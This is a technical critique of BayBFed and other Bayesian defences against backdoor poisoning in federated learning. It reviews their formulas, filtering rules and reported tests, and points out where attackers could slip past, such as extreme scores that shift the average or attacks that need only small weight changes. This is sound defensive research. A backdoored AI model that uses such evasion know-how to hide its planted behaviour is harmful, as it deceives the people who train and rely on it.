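An earlier paper, *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (Yurochkin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019), shows how to combine a Beta process with real-valued weights. Its method merges networks that clients have trained separately, which requires working out which neurons in different networks do the same job. The yes-or-no draws determine whether a client's network contains a given neuron. A separate normal distribution describes the neuron's weights, which the model treats as noisy copies of a shared original. The method was not designed to detect attacks, and Kumari and colleagues point out that a malicious client could easily get a backdoor into the merged model.

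The preprint also wrongly states that the probabilities in a Beta process add up to one. Each belongs to a different coin, so they generally don't. *Stick-Breaking Beta Processes and the Poisson Process* notes this as a difference from the Dirichlet process (the process behind the Chinese restaurant picture), whose weights do add up to one. This error doesn't directly affect BayBFed's scores.

#### A prior that vanishes and then takes over

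A concentration of 5 gives the prior the same weight as five observations. If a model has a million parameters and each counts as an observation, the prior contributes 5/1,000,005, or about 0.0005%, of the total weight in the first round. The initial model, which Kumari and colleagues chose as the baseline for all clients, therefore has almost no influence on the first posterior.

In the other term, the standard formula divides the sum by $c + l$, but the preprint divides it by $c_k\,l$ in both the main text and the appendix. The table shows three rounds for a client with a million parameters and a starting concentration of 5.

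| Client's round | Concentration before | Share of old base measure | Share of new mean, as printed | Share of new mean, standard divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.000005 | 0.2 | 0.999995 |
| Second | 1,000,005 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.5 |
| Third | 2,000,005 | 0.667 | 0.0000005 | 0.333 |

The standard divisor would make the base measure close to the average of the client's mean weights over all its rounds. With the printed divisor, the base measure is a fifth of the mean from the first round, then a tenth, then a fifteenth, and later models add practically nothing. If an attacker behaved honestly in the first round, its later models would hardly affect the posterior.

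The printed formula also divides by zero when a client's concentration is 0, a case in which the standard formula would still work. If the starting concentrations are Poisson draws with a mean of 5, about one client in 150 gets a concentration of 0. In a first round with 30 clients, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

The code may well use the correct divisor or guard against division by zero, but the mean would still be the only information about the weights in the posterior.

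### What drives the score

If the posterior carries so little information, something else must separate honest from malicious clients, most likely the cosine similarity from step 3.

Suppose that a client's training moves the model at right angles to the shared model's direction. The cosine between the client's model and the shared model is then 0.995 if the change is a tenth as long as the shared model, and 0.894 if it is half as long. A network's weights are mostly small numbers with a mean near zero, so when the server adds the cosine to each weight, the mean of the shifted weights, $\bar u_k$, is almost exactly the cosine.

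The preprint computes $p$ in three stages:

$$p \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(u^k;\, \mu_p, \sigma_p), \qquad p \leftarrow p + H_k, \qquad p \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(p;\, 1, \bar u_k)$$

$\mathcal{N}(x; a, b)$ most naturally means the height at $x$ of a normal curve with mean $a$ and standard deviation $b$. Suppose the initial weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The shifted weights lie around 1, which is 20 standard deviations away, so the first stage gives practically zero for almost every weight. The second stage adds $H_k$, which is 0.0002 after the first round if the client's mean weight is 0.001. The last stage then evaluates a normal curve centred on 1 at a point very close to 0. Only the curve's width, which is the cosine, varies much between clients.

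The final value is about 0.242 when the cosine is 0.995 and about 0.239 when it is 0.894. Doubling the client's mean weight would change the value by only 0.00005. If the malicious model were so far from the shared one that the cosine fell to 0.2, the value would drop to 0.000007. This agrees with the plot by Kumari and colleagues, in which $p$ is at or near zero for malicious clients.

On this reading, BayBFed mainly tests how large the angle is between a client's model and the shared one, and the Beta process plays little part. Kumari and colleagues argue that the cosine is hard to fake because a backdoored model has to differ somewhat from an honest one. That is true, but honest models also differ from one another, and attacks such as Neurotoxin and the edge-case backdoors need only small changes.

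The preprint's notation is ambiguous and sometimes inconsistent. It calls $\cos(w^k, w)$ a "cosine angular distance", and if this means one minus the similarity, the shift would be close to 0 instead of 1 and the weights would matter more. It also uses $\sigma_p$ as a standard deviation when introducing the prior but as a variance when defining $p$. Similarly, the product in step 4 is a standard deviation in the formula but a variance in the algorithm.

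In the preprint's plots for the image datasets, the axes for the largest divergence run to 5 or 10, but a Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms or 1 with base-2 logarithms. Such large values could arise if the code applied the formula to lists of curve heights without first scaling each list to add up to one. Doubling every number in both lists would then double the result. These scores could still separate clients, but they would also depend on factors such as the number of parameters, so they could not be compared across networks.

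### Joining the least similar cluster

BayBFed assigns a client to the cluster with the largest divergence, which is the one it fits worst, whereas a clustering method normally assigns a data point to the cluster it fits best. If a client's divergences are 0.1 from one cluster, 0.6 from another and 0.4 from a possible new one, its score is 0.6 and it joins the second cluster, regardless of how close it is to the first.

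This can hide the contrast the method needs. Suppose the honest clients have formed one cluster and the malicious clients another, with a divergence of 0.5 between them. Every client is then at about 0 from its own group and 0.5 from the other. Honest and malicious clients both get a score of 0.5, and each joins the other group's cluster. BayBFed calculates $p$ and $q$ by different formulas, so real scores may differ, but any separation between the groups then comes from the difference between those formulas rather than from the clustering.

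The part of BayBFed that Kumari and colleagues call CRP-Jensen uses less of the Chinese restaurant process (CRP) than its name suggests. It keeps the option of opening a new cluster, but it chooses clusters deterministically, without using the number of members or the constant $\alpha$, so it does not favour large clusters.

Cluster sizes do appear when the server updates a cluster's mean. For a cluster with $n_c$ members, the printed rule is

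$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_c\,\tau_c\,\bar u_k + \tau_0\,\mu_0}{n_c\,\tau_c + \tau_0}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the mean that the server assumes for a new cluster, and $\tau_c$ and $\tau_0$ are precisions, which express how much confidence to place in each figure. This is the textbook posterior for the mean of a normal distribution, with one difference. The textbook version uses the average of all the members where the printed rule has $\bar u_k$, the mean for the newest client. Suppose nine members average 1.0 and a tenth arrives with 0.2. With a weak prior, the textbook mean would be 0.92, but the printed rule gives about 0.2, as though all ten members had sent the newcomer's model.

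The order in which the server handles clients can affect their scores, because BayBFed's clusters change after every client and the last client is scored against different clusters from the first. In the Chinese restaurant process, order does not affect the probability of the final grouping, and Kumari and colleagues apply this property to BayBFed. When they shuffled the clients in a test on CIFAR-10, the backdoor still failed. The effect of order may be harmless when honest and malicious scores are far apart.

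### Removing clients with above-average scores

Under the filter's main rule, the server keeps only the clients whose scores are below the average for all clients in that round.

| Scores | Average | Clients kept | Clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 honest at about 1.0, 2 malicious at 4.0 | 1.6 | 8 honest | 2 malicious |
| 15 honest at about 1.0, 15 malicious at 4.0 | 2.5 | 15 honest | 15 malicious |
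| 5 honest at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 | 1.0 | 2 honest | 3 honest |
| 7 honest at about 1.0, 3 malicious at 4.0, 4.0 and 40 | 5.5 | 7 honest, 2 malicious | 1 malicious |

The rule works best in the first two rows, where malicious clients all score much higher than honest ones. The average then falls between the two groups, whatever their sizes, so the operator doesn't have to estimate the number of attackers, unlike with RLR's learning threshold.

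The third row has no attacker, but the server still discards three of the five clients. The filter removes at least one client in every round, because the scores can't all be below their own average. When honest scores are spread evenly around the average, it removes about half of the clients. If all the scores were equal, none would be below the average and the server would have nothing to combine. A client with unusual data may repeatedly score above the average, and the shared model would then learn little from it.

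A small number of attackers causes a milder form of the same problem. If one of 30 clients is malicious and scores 4.0, while the honest scores average 1.0, the overall average is only 1.1. The filter then removes any honest client that scores 1.1 or more, along with the attacker. Kumari and colleagues report that in several of their tests the filter removed every malicious client and no honest one. This requires the honest scores to vary little compared with the gap between honest and malicious scores.

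One extreme score can let malicious clients pass the filter. In the last row, the client at 40 pulls the average up to 5.5, so the two malicious clients at 4.0 fall below it and pass. A median would be harder to shift this way, but keeping only clients below the median would always discard at least half of them.

### Removing repeated scores

Kumari and colleagues also noticed that in some tests, especially on network traffic from smart devices, the malicious clients all had the same score, different from the honest clients' scores. They therefore added a rule that removes a client if its score already appears in that round.

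This rule matters only when the repeated scores are below the average, since the server removes the others anyway. The text describes the malicious scores as similar, but the check looks for a value that is already present. Two scores that differ in the last decimal place would pass an exact check, while a looser check could remove honest clients, whose scores may also be close together. If the eight honest clients in the first row of the table all scored exactly 1.0, the rule would remove all of them.

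The algorithm printed in the preprint doesn't carry out this rule. It keeps a client if the client's score is *not* in the stored list of scores, but that list already contains every client's score, so the condition is never true. The algorithm therefore selects clients only by a separate test, which keeps every client with a below-average score, whether or not the score is repeated.

Correcting the check to compare each client with the *other* clients would not be enough. The algorithm keeps a client that passes either test, but according to the text, the server should remove a client that fails either one. A lone attacker with a score of 4.0 would stay in because no other client had that score. An honest client with a unique, below-average score would pass both tests, and the server would add its model to the list twice.

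The printed workflow may also enter the same score in that list several times, because it stores a client's score inside the loop that compares the client with each cluster. The filter then adds up the whole list but divides by the number of clients. In the example with eight clients at 1.0 and two at 4.0, storing each score three times would raise the "average" from 1.6 to 4.8, and the server would keep all ten clients. The authors' program probably stores each score once, since the filter could hardly have worked otherwise.

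The difference between the paper's text and its printed algorithm can decide whether a backdoor gets through. Suppose eight honest clients have scores of 0.12, 0.13 and so on up to 0.19, and two malicious clients both score 0.05. The average score is 0.134. Under the two rules in the text, the server removes the malicious pair for having the same score and six honest clients for scoring above the average, so only the honest clients at 0.12 and 0.13 remain. Under the printed algorithm, the server also keeps the malicious pair, which then makes up half of the updates it averages.

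## What BayBFed's own tests show

Kumari and colleagues report that BayBFed stopped the backdoor in all their experiments, usually by removing every malicious client and no honest one. A later paper with three of the same authors reports a rerun of BayBFed on three of the original datasets. The backdoor failed again on two of them but succeeded completely on the third.

### Datasets, clients and attacks

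The original tests used five datasets. Three of them, CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, contain images. The fourth contains Reddit posts, with each author treated as a client, and was used to train a model to predict the next word. The fifth contains network traffic from smart devices in homes and offices, and was used to train a model that learns which packet normally comes next, so that it can flag intrusions.

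Most tests had 30 clients in each round, or 60 for network traffic, and 20% to 50% of the clients were malicious. The 50% case exceeds BayBFed's own threat model, in which the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients. FLAME could not work at 50%, because it keeps a cluster that must contain more than half of the models.

Kumari and colleagues used all five datasets to test BayBFed against the constrain-and-scale attack, which trains a malicious model to look normal and then enlarges its update. They used only CIFAR-10 to test the defence against an edge-case backdoor, which relies on rare inputs.

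| Attack and dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BayBFed | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, BayBFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 90.5% | 92.2% |
| Constrain-and-scale, Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Constrain-and-scale, network traffic | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Constrain-and-scale, Fashion-MNIST | 71% | 2% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Constrain-and-scale, MNIST | 43% | 0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
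| Edge-case, CIFAR-10 | 33.16% | 4.02% | 88.42% | 82.82% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.6% without an attack, so BayBFed recovered most of the accuracy lost to the constrain-and-scale attack. The remaining 2% on Fashion-MNIST may be chance errors rather than a backdoor, because a model that misclassifies 15% of ordinary images will sometimes assign them to the attacker's class.

The edge-case result is harder to interpret. An unattacked model already gave the attacker's label to 11.22% of the edge-case inputs, so the attack added only about 22 percentage points. BayBFed brought the rate well below 11.22%, but accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%. Accuracy should have stayed about the same if the filter had removed only malicious clients, so it may have removed many honest ones too. Kumari and colleagues give no detection rates for this attack and do not discuss the drop in accuracy.

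The edge-case attack in BayBFed's tests was also fairly weak. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a defence that looks for backdoors in the frequency patterns of model weights, reports an edge-case attack on CIFAR-10 that succeeded 73.4% of the time without a defence. It does not test BayBFed against that attack.

### The comparison with other defences

Kumari and colleagues compared BayBFed with seven other defences on CIFAR-10, Reddit and network traffic, using only the constrain-and-scale attack. The seven were Krum, the median, FoolsGold, FLAME, clipping with noise, AFA, which leaves out models that are too far from the average model, and Auror, which filters out abnormal parameters. They did not test RLR, so the comparison cannot show whether BayBFed or RLR works better.

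FLAME also reduced attack success to 0% on all three datasets, with accuracy slightly below BayBFed's: 91.9% against 92.2% on CIFAR-10, 22.3% against 22.6% on Reddit, and 99.8% against 100% on network traffic. The median also stopped the backdoor on all three, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 50.1%.

The 0.3-point gap in accuracy between BayBFed and FLAME on CIFAR-10 is too small to mean much. Kumari and colleagues give one figure per test and don't report how much it varies between runs. In their other CIFAR-10 tests, BayBFed's accuracy varied by 0.4 points, from 92.1% to 92.5%.

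FLAME's three pairs of figures are also identical to those Nguyen and colleagues published when they introduced it. Three of BayBFed's authors had worked on FLAME, and they modelled their experiments on FLAME's, so they may have reused its results. That would be reasonable if the settings matched exactly, but differences of a few tenths of a point between FLAME and BayBFed could then come from separate training runs.

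The network-traffic test is better evidence for BayBFed. Kumari and colleagues point out that FLAME's loss of 0.2 points means two misclassified packets in every thousand, enough to make users ignore the alerts. FLAME also excluded 17 honest models in that test, while BayBFed excluded none.

### Perfect detection, but only under attack

On CIFAR-10, Reddit and network traffic, BayBFed identified 100% of the malicious updates and 100% of the honest ones. Kumari and colleagues report the same result at every share of malicious updates from 20% to 50%. In another test, the number of clients varied randomly between 40 and 90 from round to round, and the attack success rate stayed at 0%.

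Those detection rates cannot hold in a round without an attacker, because the filter always removes at least one client. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an attack-free run of BayBFed. The "benign setting" in the comparison is plain FedAvg without an attack.

This omission is serious because most rounds in a real federation may have no attacker. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server samples 30 at random, about 74% of rounds will include no malicious clients. An operator would need to know how many honest clients BayBFed removes in those rounds, and whether it keeps removing the same ones.

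A large malicious share also makes filtering easier, because it raises the average that honest clients must score below. With 15 malicious clients among 30, this average is halfway between the honest group's average and the malicious group's. With six, it is a fifth of the way up from the honest group's average, and with one, a thirtieth. Kumari and colleagues did not report detection rates for any malicious share below 20%.

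The model had probably also learned the main task before the attack began. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 92.2% even when each client held images of only one class. Hsu and colleagues reached 30.1% with plain FedAvg in their most skewed setting, so 92.2% would be very hard to explain if training had started from scratch. Honest clients change a trained model very little, which makes a large malicious change easier to spot. This would favour BayBFed if its score depends mainly on the angle between a client's model and the shared one, as its formulas suggest. Early in training, honest clients change the model more, so their scores might overlap with those of malicious clients.

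#### How hard was the unequal data?

Kumari and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 client a main class and varied how many of its images came from that class. BayBFed's detection was perfect at every level tested, from an even mix to a single class per client.

BayBFed's single-class test may be easier than it seems. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) retested nine defences that filter clients, including FLAME but not BayBFed, on several kinds of unequal data. Against a distributed backdoor on CIFAR-10, FLAME worked when each client held exactly two classes but failed, with an attack success rate of 91.87%, when the class mix came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1. Honest clients still formed a recognisable group in the two-class split, but they differed too much from one another in the Dirichlet split. BayBFed's single-class split is as regular as the two-class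 one, so the test is weak evidence of how the filter would handle less regular data.

### The adaptive test

Kumari and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows that the server uses BayBFed and tries to make the base measure, the part of the posterior that reflects the client's weights, look normal. Each malicious client minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BM}}$$

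The first term measures errors on the main task and the backdoor. The second penalises an abnormal base measure, and the attacker estimates what is normal by training a model on clean data. The test used CIFAR-10, with 20 honest and 10 malicious clients.

| α | Malicious clients removed | Honest clients removed | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 0% | 92.33% |
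| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 92.25% |
| 0 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 0% | 92.14% |

At α = 1 the evasion term disappears, so the attacker makes no attempt to hide. At α = 0 only the evasion term remains, so the malicious clients are no longer training a backdoor, and all ten passed the filter. Kumari and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade detection only by giving up accuracy, and that the models that get through do no harm. The second conclusion is true of the α = 0 run only because no client was training a backdoor.

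The run with α = 0 is the closest the paper comes to an attack-free round, and the filter removed three honest clients in it. If it removed them because they scored above the average, their scores were unusually high. The other 27 scores would then be below the average, so the three would have to be, on average, nine times as far above it as the 27 were below.

Only the test at α = 0.5 examines the trade-off between planting a backdoor and hiding it. BayBFed caught every malicious client at that value and none at zero, so malicious clients must begin to escape detection somewhere in between. Tests at α = 0.1 or 0.01 could have helped show whether the backdoor still works at that point.

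Even α = 0.5 may have involved very little evasion. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, note that a term much smaller than the rest of the loss has almost no effect on training. In BayBFed's printed formula, the base measure depends on a client's weights only through their mean. If two clients' mean weights were 0.0010 and 0.0012, their base measures would differ by only 0.00004 in the first round. The classification loss is usually thousands of times larger. Unless Kumari and colleagues rescaled the evasion term, weighting both terms equally would have barely changed the attack, which would explain why the results at 0.5 and 1 are so similar.

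The attacker may also have been trying to disguise the wrong quantity, since the formulas suggest that the score depends far more on the cosine similarity between the client's model and the shared model than on the base measure. A malicious client has both models and can calculate this similarity exactly, although, as Kumari and colleagues point out, it cannot predict the clusters' distributions because the server calculates them during the round. An attack that kept the similarity within the range seen among honest clients would have been a harder test.

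#### Less poisoned data

In an appendix, Kumari and colleagues tried a second adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, varying the poisoned share of the malicious clients' training data from 1% to 75%. BayBFed identified all the malicious clients at every level. But without any defence, attack success was zero until the poisoned share reached 11%, so below that share there was no working backdoor to stop. This also weakens a test in the main paper that counts poisoned shares of 5% and 10% on CIFAR-10 among BayBFed's successes.

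It is not clear what the filter was detecting at these low levels. A client with 1% poisoned data should train a nearly normal model, but BayBFed still told it apart from every honest client. The filter may have been reacting to how malicious clients trained or scaled their updates. Running the same malicious procedure on entirely clean data would test this, but the paper has no such control.

### Attacks that were not tried

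None of the tests used a trigger that the attacker had optimised or made imperceptible. A3FL, FTA and Venomancer, which use such triggers, all appeared after BayBFed's preprint of January 2023. Kumari and colleagues also did not test DBA, which splits a trigger among clients, or Neurotoxin, although both attacks were already available and their paper cites DBA.

These attacks matter because BayBFed can remove a malicious client only if its model looks different from honest ones. A trigger tuned to the shared model can work with smaller changes to the weights, and FTA was designed to use such a trigger. BayBFed succeeded against constrain-and-scale, but that attack enlarges the malicious update, so the result is weak evidence that BayBFed would stop an attack that needs no scaling.

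### The rerun in *FreqFed*

Fereidooni and colleagues tested BayBFed alongside their own defence, repeating the constrain-and-scale attack with 25% malicious clients. On Reddit, BayBFed again reduced attack success to 0%, with accuracy of 22.5%. On CIFAR-10, it also reduced attack success to 0%, with accuracy of 86.3%, compared with 86.6% for an unattacked model. On network traffic, however, the backdoor succeeded 100% of the time.

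Several other defences also performed differently in the two papers. The table shows their attack success rates.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, Kumari and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Fereidooni and colleagues | Network traffic, Kumari and colleagues | Network traffic, Fereidooni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AFA | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Auror | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
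| FoolsGold | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clipping with noise | 0% | 0% | 14.8% | 86.6% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| FLAME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BayBFed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

On network traffic, four of the eight defences had substantially different results in the rerun, so the settings probably differed in some important way. An unattacked model also reached only 96.7% accuracy, compared with 100% in the original. FLAME stopped the backdoor both times, so it looks more dependable than BayBFed on this dataset.

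BayBFed's failure may have a more specific cause. On network traffic, the original filter relied on the rule against repeated scores, but the algorithm printed in the preprint does not implement that rule. If the rerun followed the printed algorithm, malicious clients with identical, below-average scores would have passed the filter. This is only a guess, since Fereidooni and colleagues do not comment on the failure.

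They suggest that BayBFed may not work when attackers insert several different backdoors at once, but give no results to support this. Kumari and colleagues had tested BayBFed against malicious clients that each planted one to four backdoors in the network-traffic model, and reported 0% attack success.

Fereidooni and colleagues also tested BayBFed against untargeted attacks, which it was not designed to stop. When 49% of the clients trained on randomly changed labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 35.8% without a defence and 59.8% with BayBFed, compared with 77.3% without an attack. Most other defences did worse than BayBFed, but FLAME did better, at 65.4%. The result still counts against the claim that BayBFed's probability measure captures every change made in local training, because random labels change training drastically and BayBFed prevented only a little over half of the loss in accuracy.

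The rerun is not independent, because Rieger, Fereidooni and Sadeghi are authors of both papers. It also appeared in a paper promoting a competing defence. No group without a member of the original team appears to have published a retest of BayBFed. The rerun repeated the CIFAR-10 and Reddit results against constrain-and-scale, but the network-traffic result is in dispute. Only the original paper reports the perfect detection on unequal data and the results against edge-case and adaptive attacks.

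## Other Bayesian defences

BayBFed either keeps a client's model or removes it. A server can instead calculate the probability that each client is honest and use it as the client's weight in the average. A suspicious client then loses most of its influence, and nobody has to choose a cut-off.

### From distance to probability

Suppose the server measures how far each client's update lies from the typical one. It assumes that 80% of clients are honest, that honest deviations follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that corrupted ones follow a wider curve with a standard deviation of 5. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a client at distance $d$ is honest:

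$$\pi(d) = \frac{0.8\,\mathcal{N}(d;0,1)}{0.8\,\mathcal{N}(d;0,1) + 0.2\,\mathcal{N}(d;0,5)}$$

At a distance of 3, the honest curve has a height of 0.0044 and the corrupted curve a height of 0.0666. Multiplying these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.0035 and 0.0133, so the probability of honesty is 0.0035/0.0168, or about 0.21.

| Distance | Probability of honesty | Probability × distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
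| 2 | 0.75 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The last column shows roughly how much the client shifts the average. This effect peaks at a distance of about 2 and then falls sharply, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a huge update. An honest client with unusual data also gets only 0.21 at a distance of 3, but a hard filter might have removed it.

A poisoned update at a distance of 0.5 gets 0.95, and an update exactly at the centre would get no more. The method limits the damage from outliers, but it cannot detect a backdoor in an update that looks ordinary, and several attacks are designed to produce such updates.

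### Bayesian Robust Aggregation

In the example, someone had to supply the 80% share of honest clients. Bayesian Robust Aggregation (2025) estimates this share from the client updates. It adapts an approach from *Adaptive Robust Learning using Latent Bernoulli Variables* (2023), which gives each data item a hidden yes-or-no variable indicating whether it is sound. In the federated version, the items are client updates.

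Let $\mu$ be the mean update the server wants to find and $r$ the share of honest clients. The server does not know which clients are honest, so it adds up the likelihood over every possible combination. With 20 clients there are more than a million combinations, but because the model treats clients as independent, the sum reduces to a product with one factor per client:

$$p(\Delta^1,\dots,\Delta^n \mid \mu, r) = \prod_{k=1}^{n}\Big[r\,p_{\text{hon}}(\Delta^k \mid \mu) + (1-r)\,p_{\text{cor}}(\Delta^k)\Big]$$

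Statisticians call this marginalising out the hidden variables. Here $p_{\text{hon}}$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, and $p_{\text{cor}}$ describes the corrupted updates. The server looks for the mean update that maximises the product.

It does so indirectly, by raising a lower bound on the logarithm of the likelihood. The bound rewards a mean update that lies close to the clients with a high probability of honesty, and penalises probabilities that stray from the prior share $r$. The server repeats three steps until the numbers settle:

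1. Calculate each client's probability of honesty, $\pi_k$, from the current $\mu$ and $r$.
2. Recalculate the mean update as a weighted average, $\mu = \sum_k \pi_k \Delta^k / \sum_k \pi_k$.
3. Set $r$ to the average of the probabilities.

Because of the third step, the operator doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. Suppose four honest clients send 0 for a single parameter and one malicious client sends 10, so the plain average is 2. With the curves from the earlier example and a starting $r$ of 0.8, the honest clients, at distance 2, get a probability of 0.75, and the malicious client, at distance 8, gets almost zero. The mean moves to 0 after one step. Further repetitions bring $r$ to 0.75, close to the true share of honest clients, 0.8. Starting from 0.5 gives the same result. By contrast, RLR's threshold and Krum's $f$ both depend on a guess about the attackers.

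#### One number per client

Bayesian Robust Aggregation reduces each update to its distance from the mean update, because a full normal distribution over all the parameters would overwhelm the prior. In a model with a million parameters, the log-likelihoods of two clients could differ by 5,000 even if their squared deviations differed by only 1% of the honest variance, and no plausible value of $r$ would noticeably change the result. Using only the distance keeps the prior relevant but discards information about the update's direction and which parameters it changes. A change concentrated on the few parameters that carry a backdoor therefore counts the same as harmless noise of equal length spread over the whole model.

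The method comes with a proof about a simpler rule, which knows that $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious and averages the $n - m$ updates that lie closest together. The squared distance between that average and the true honest average is at most

$$4\left(1 + \frac{m}{n-2m}\right)$$

times the honest clients' mean squared distance from their own average. For 20 clients, the factor is 5.3 with four attackers, 12 with eight and 22 with nine. The bound limits how far attackers can move the model, not what the movement does. As Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues argued for edge-case backdoors, a small change in the weights can be enough.

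#### Tests with a backdoor and three other attacks

The tests used 20 clients and the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Three of the four attacks aimed to ruin accuracy by reversing and enlarging updates, shifting every label to the next class, or sending random noise. The fourth was a backdoor attack, in which malicious clients added two short parallel lines to pictures from one class and relabelled them as another.

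The table gives the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the malicious clients attacked only intermittently.

| Server's rule | 20% malicious | 40% malicious | Up to 45%, intermittent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Median | 40–47% | 100% | 97% |
| Trimmed mean | 98% | 100% | 97% |
| Geometric median | 15% | 96% | 30% |
| Multi-Krum | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Bayesian Robust Aggregation | 8% | 8% | 8% |

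Main-task accuracy with the Bayesian method was 91%, within a point of FedAvg's. The attack success rate was 1% on Fashion-MNIST, zero on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure may not come from a backdoor, because the attackers wanted aeroplanes classified as ships, which a model without a backdoor sometimes confuses, and the rate did not change with the number of attackers. A run without an attacker would have shown whether it did, but the tests define no attack success rate for that case.

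Multi-Krum did as well as the Bayesian method against the backdoor. In these runs, the number of updates it kept was set in advance, for example to 16 of 20 when four clients were malicious. In a further experiment, it always kept 12 while the malicious share varied, and it still stopped the backdoor. The Bayesian method is therefore more convenient, but it does not give stronger protection. It did slightly worse in one case, reaching 83% to 85% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST when 40% of clients sent random noise, compared with Multi-Krum's 89%.

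The backdoor was also conspicuous. Malicious clients trained first on poisoned pictures alone, then on a mixture of poisoned and clean pictures to restore ordinary accuracy. Skipping the first stage made the backdoor weak, so the version that worked probably changed their models a lot. On CIFAR-10, the attack began only after 200 rounds of honest training, which makes a large malicious update easier to spot. None of the four attacks tried to keep malicious updates within the range of honest ones, where the worked example shows that the method cannot detect them.

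### FedBayes: comparing weights with the previous model

Vucovich, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *FedBayes*, judge a client's weights by how probable they are given the shared model that the server sent out. For each layer of that model, the server calculates the mean and standard deviation of the weights and treats them as a normal distribution. It then uses the cumulative probability $\Phi$, the share of the distribution that lies below a given value. If the shared model has the weight $g$ and the client returns $c$, the client's influence on that weight is

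$$P = 1 - 100\,\big(\Phi(g) - \Phi(c)\big)$$

The server multiplies each client's weight by that client's $P$, adds the results and divides by the sum of the $P$ values. The factor of 100 is there because malicious and honest weights differed only slightly on this scale. In an example from Vucovich and colleagues, a difference of 0.003 reduces a client's influence to 0.7.

The method uses the term "prior" but doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It never compares the hypothesis that an update is honest with the hypothesis that it is malicious, and $P$ is not a probability, since it can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

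The printed formula also treats increases and decreases differently. For example, suppose a layer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the shared weight is 0.01. Seven honest clients return 0.01 and a malicious client returns 0.06. The malicious client's difference in cumulative probability is −0.306, so its influence is 31.6, while each honest client's is 1. The new weight is 0.051, compared with 0.016 under a plain average.

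The formula needs a floor at zero as well as the absolute difference that the explanation in the text implies. With the absolute difference alone, the malicious client's influence would become −29.6 and the sum of the influences would also be negative, so the new weight would be 0.076, beyond what the attacker sent. The program may have had a floor, since the experiments would otherwise be hard to explain.

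Those experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, with models pretrained to about 80% and 60% accuracy respectively. Eight clients had similar data, and one of them added a cross to 70% of its pictures and relabelled them as the digit 2 in MNIST or as birds in CIFAR-10. Vucovich and colleagues then added the cross to half of the test pictures and measured accuracy on the whole set. A model with a fully working backdoor would score about 50% at best.

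With FedBayes, accuracy was 98% on MNIST and 67% on CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't report attack success rates, but the accuracy figures put an upper limit on them. On MNIST, 2% of all the pictures were misclassified, so even if every error was on a picture with the cross, the backdoor worked on at most 4% of those pictures. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives a limit of 66%, so we can conclude little about whether the backdoor survived.

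FedBayes was unaffected when the malicious client claimed to have twice as much data, because it ignores reported dataset sizes. The comparison covered only FedAvg and three related methods for faster training, none of which is a defence. In a separate test with more clients, FedBayes began to fail when over 35% were malicious.

### FedXPro: reconstructing a client's distance

Indrasiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *FedXPro*, return to a hard filter but learn from each round what an honest client looks like. The server proceeds as follows:

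1. It finds the geometric median of the clients' models and measures each model's distance from it.
2. It takes the closest half of the clients as honest. Their distances serve as the prior.
3. It turns every client's distance into a bell-shaped curve centred on that distance.
4. A small neural network tries to rebuild each client's curve by combining the curves of the closest half. It repeatedly compares its attempt with the target and strengthens whichever stored curves reduce the error.
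5. The server removes clients whose reconstruction is close to zero and applies FedAvg to the rest.

Suppose the closest half of the clients lie at distances between 1.0 and 1.2, and each curve has a width of 0.1. A client at 1.3 overlaps with the stored curves, so the network can rebuild part of its curve. A client at 5 has practically no overlap, so it fails the test. The printed formula for the last step reverses the test and keeps clients with a low reconstruction, but the text and the algorithm both remove them.

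The network receives only one distance per client, so two models at the same distance get the same result, whichever parameters they changed. A client in the closest half should always pass, because the stored curves include its own. A malicious client that stays near the median is therefore hard to detect and also becomes part of the standard for judging the others.

Indrasiri and colleagues tested FedXPro with 50 clients, 20 of them malicious, against flipped labels, several kinds of image noise, and two attacks based on adversarial examples. None of these planted a backdoor with a trigger.

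| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FedAvg, flipped labels | FedXPro, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.97% | 79.21% | 94.12% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.98% | 81.12% | 91.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.97% | 22.67% | 65.68% |

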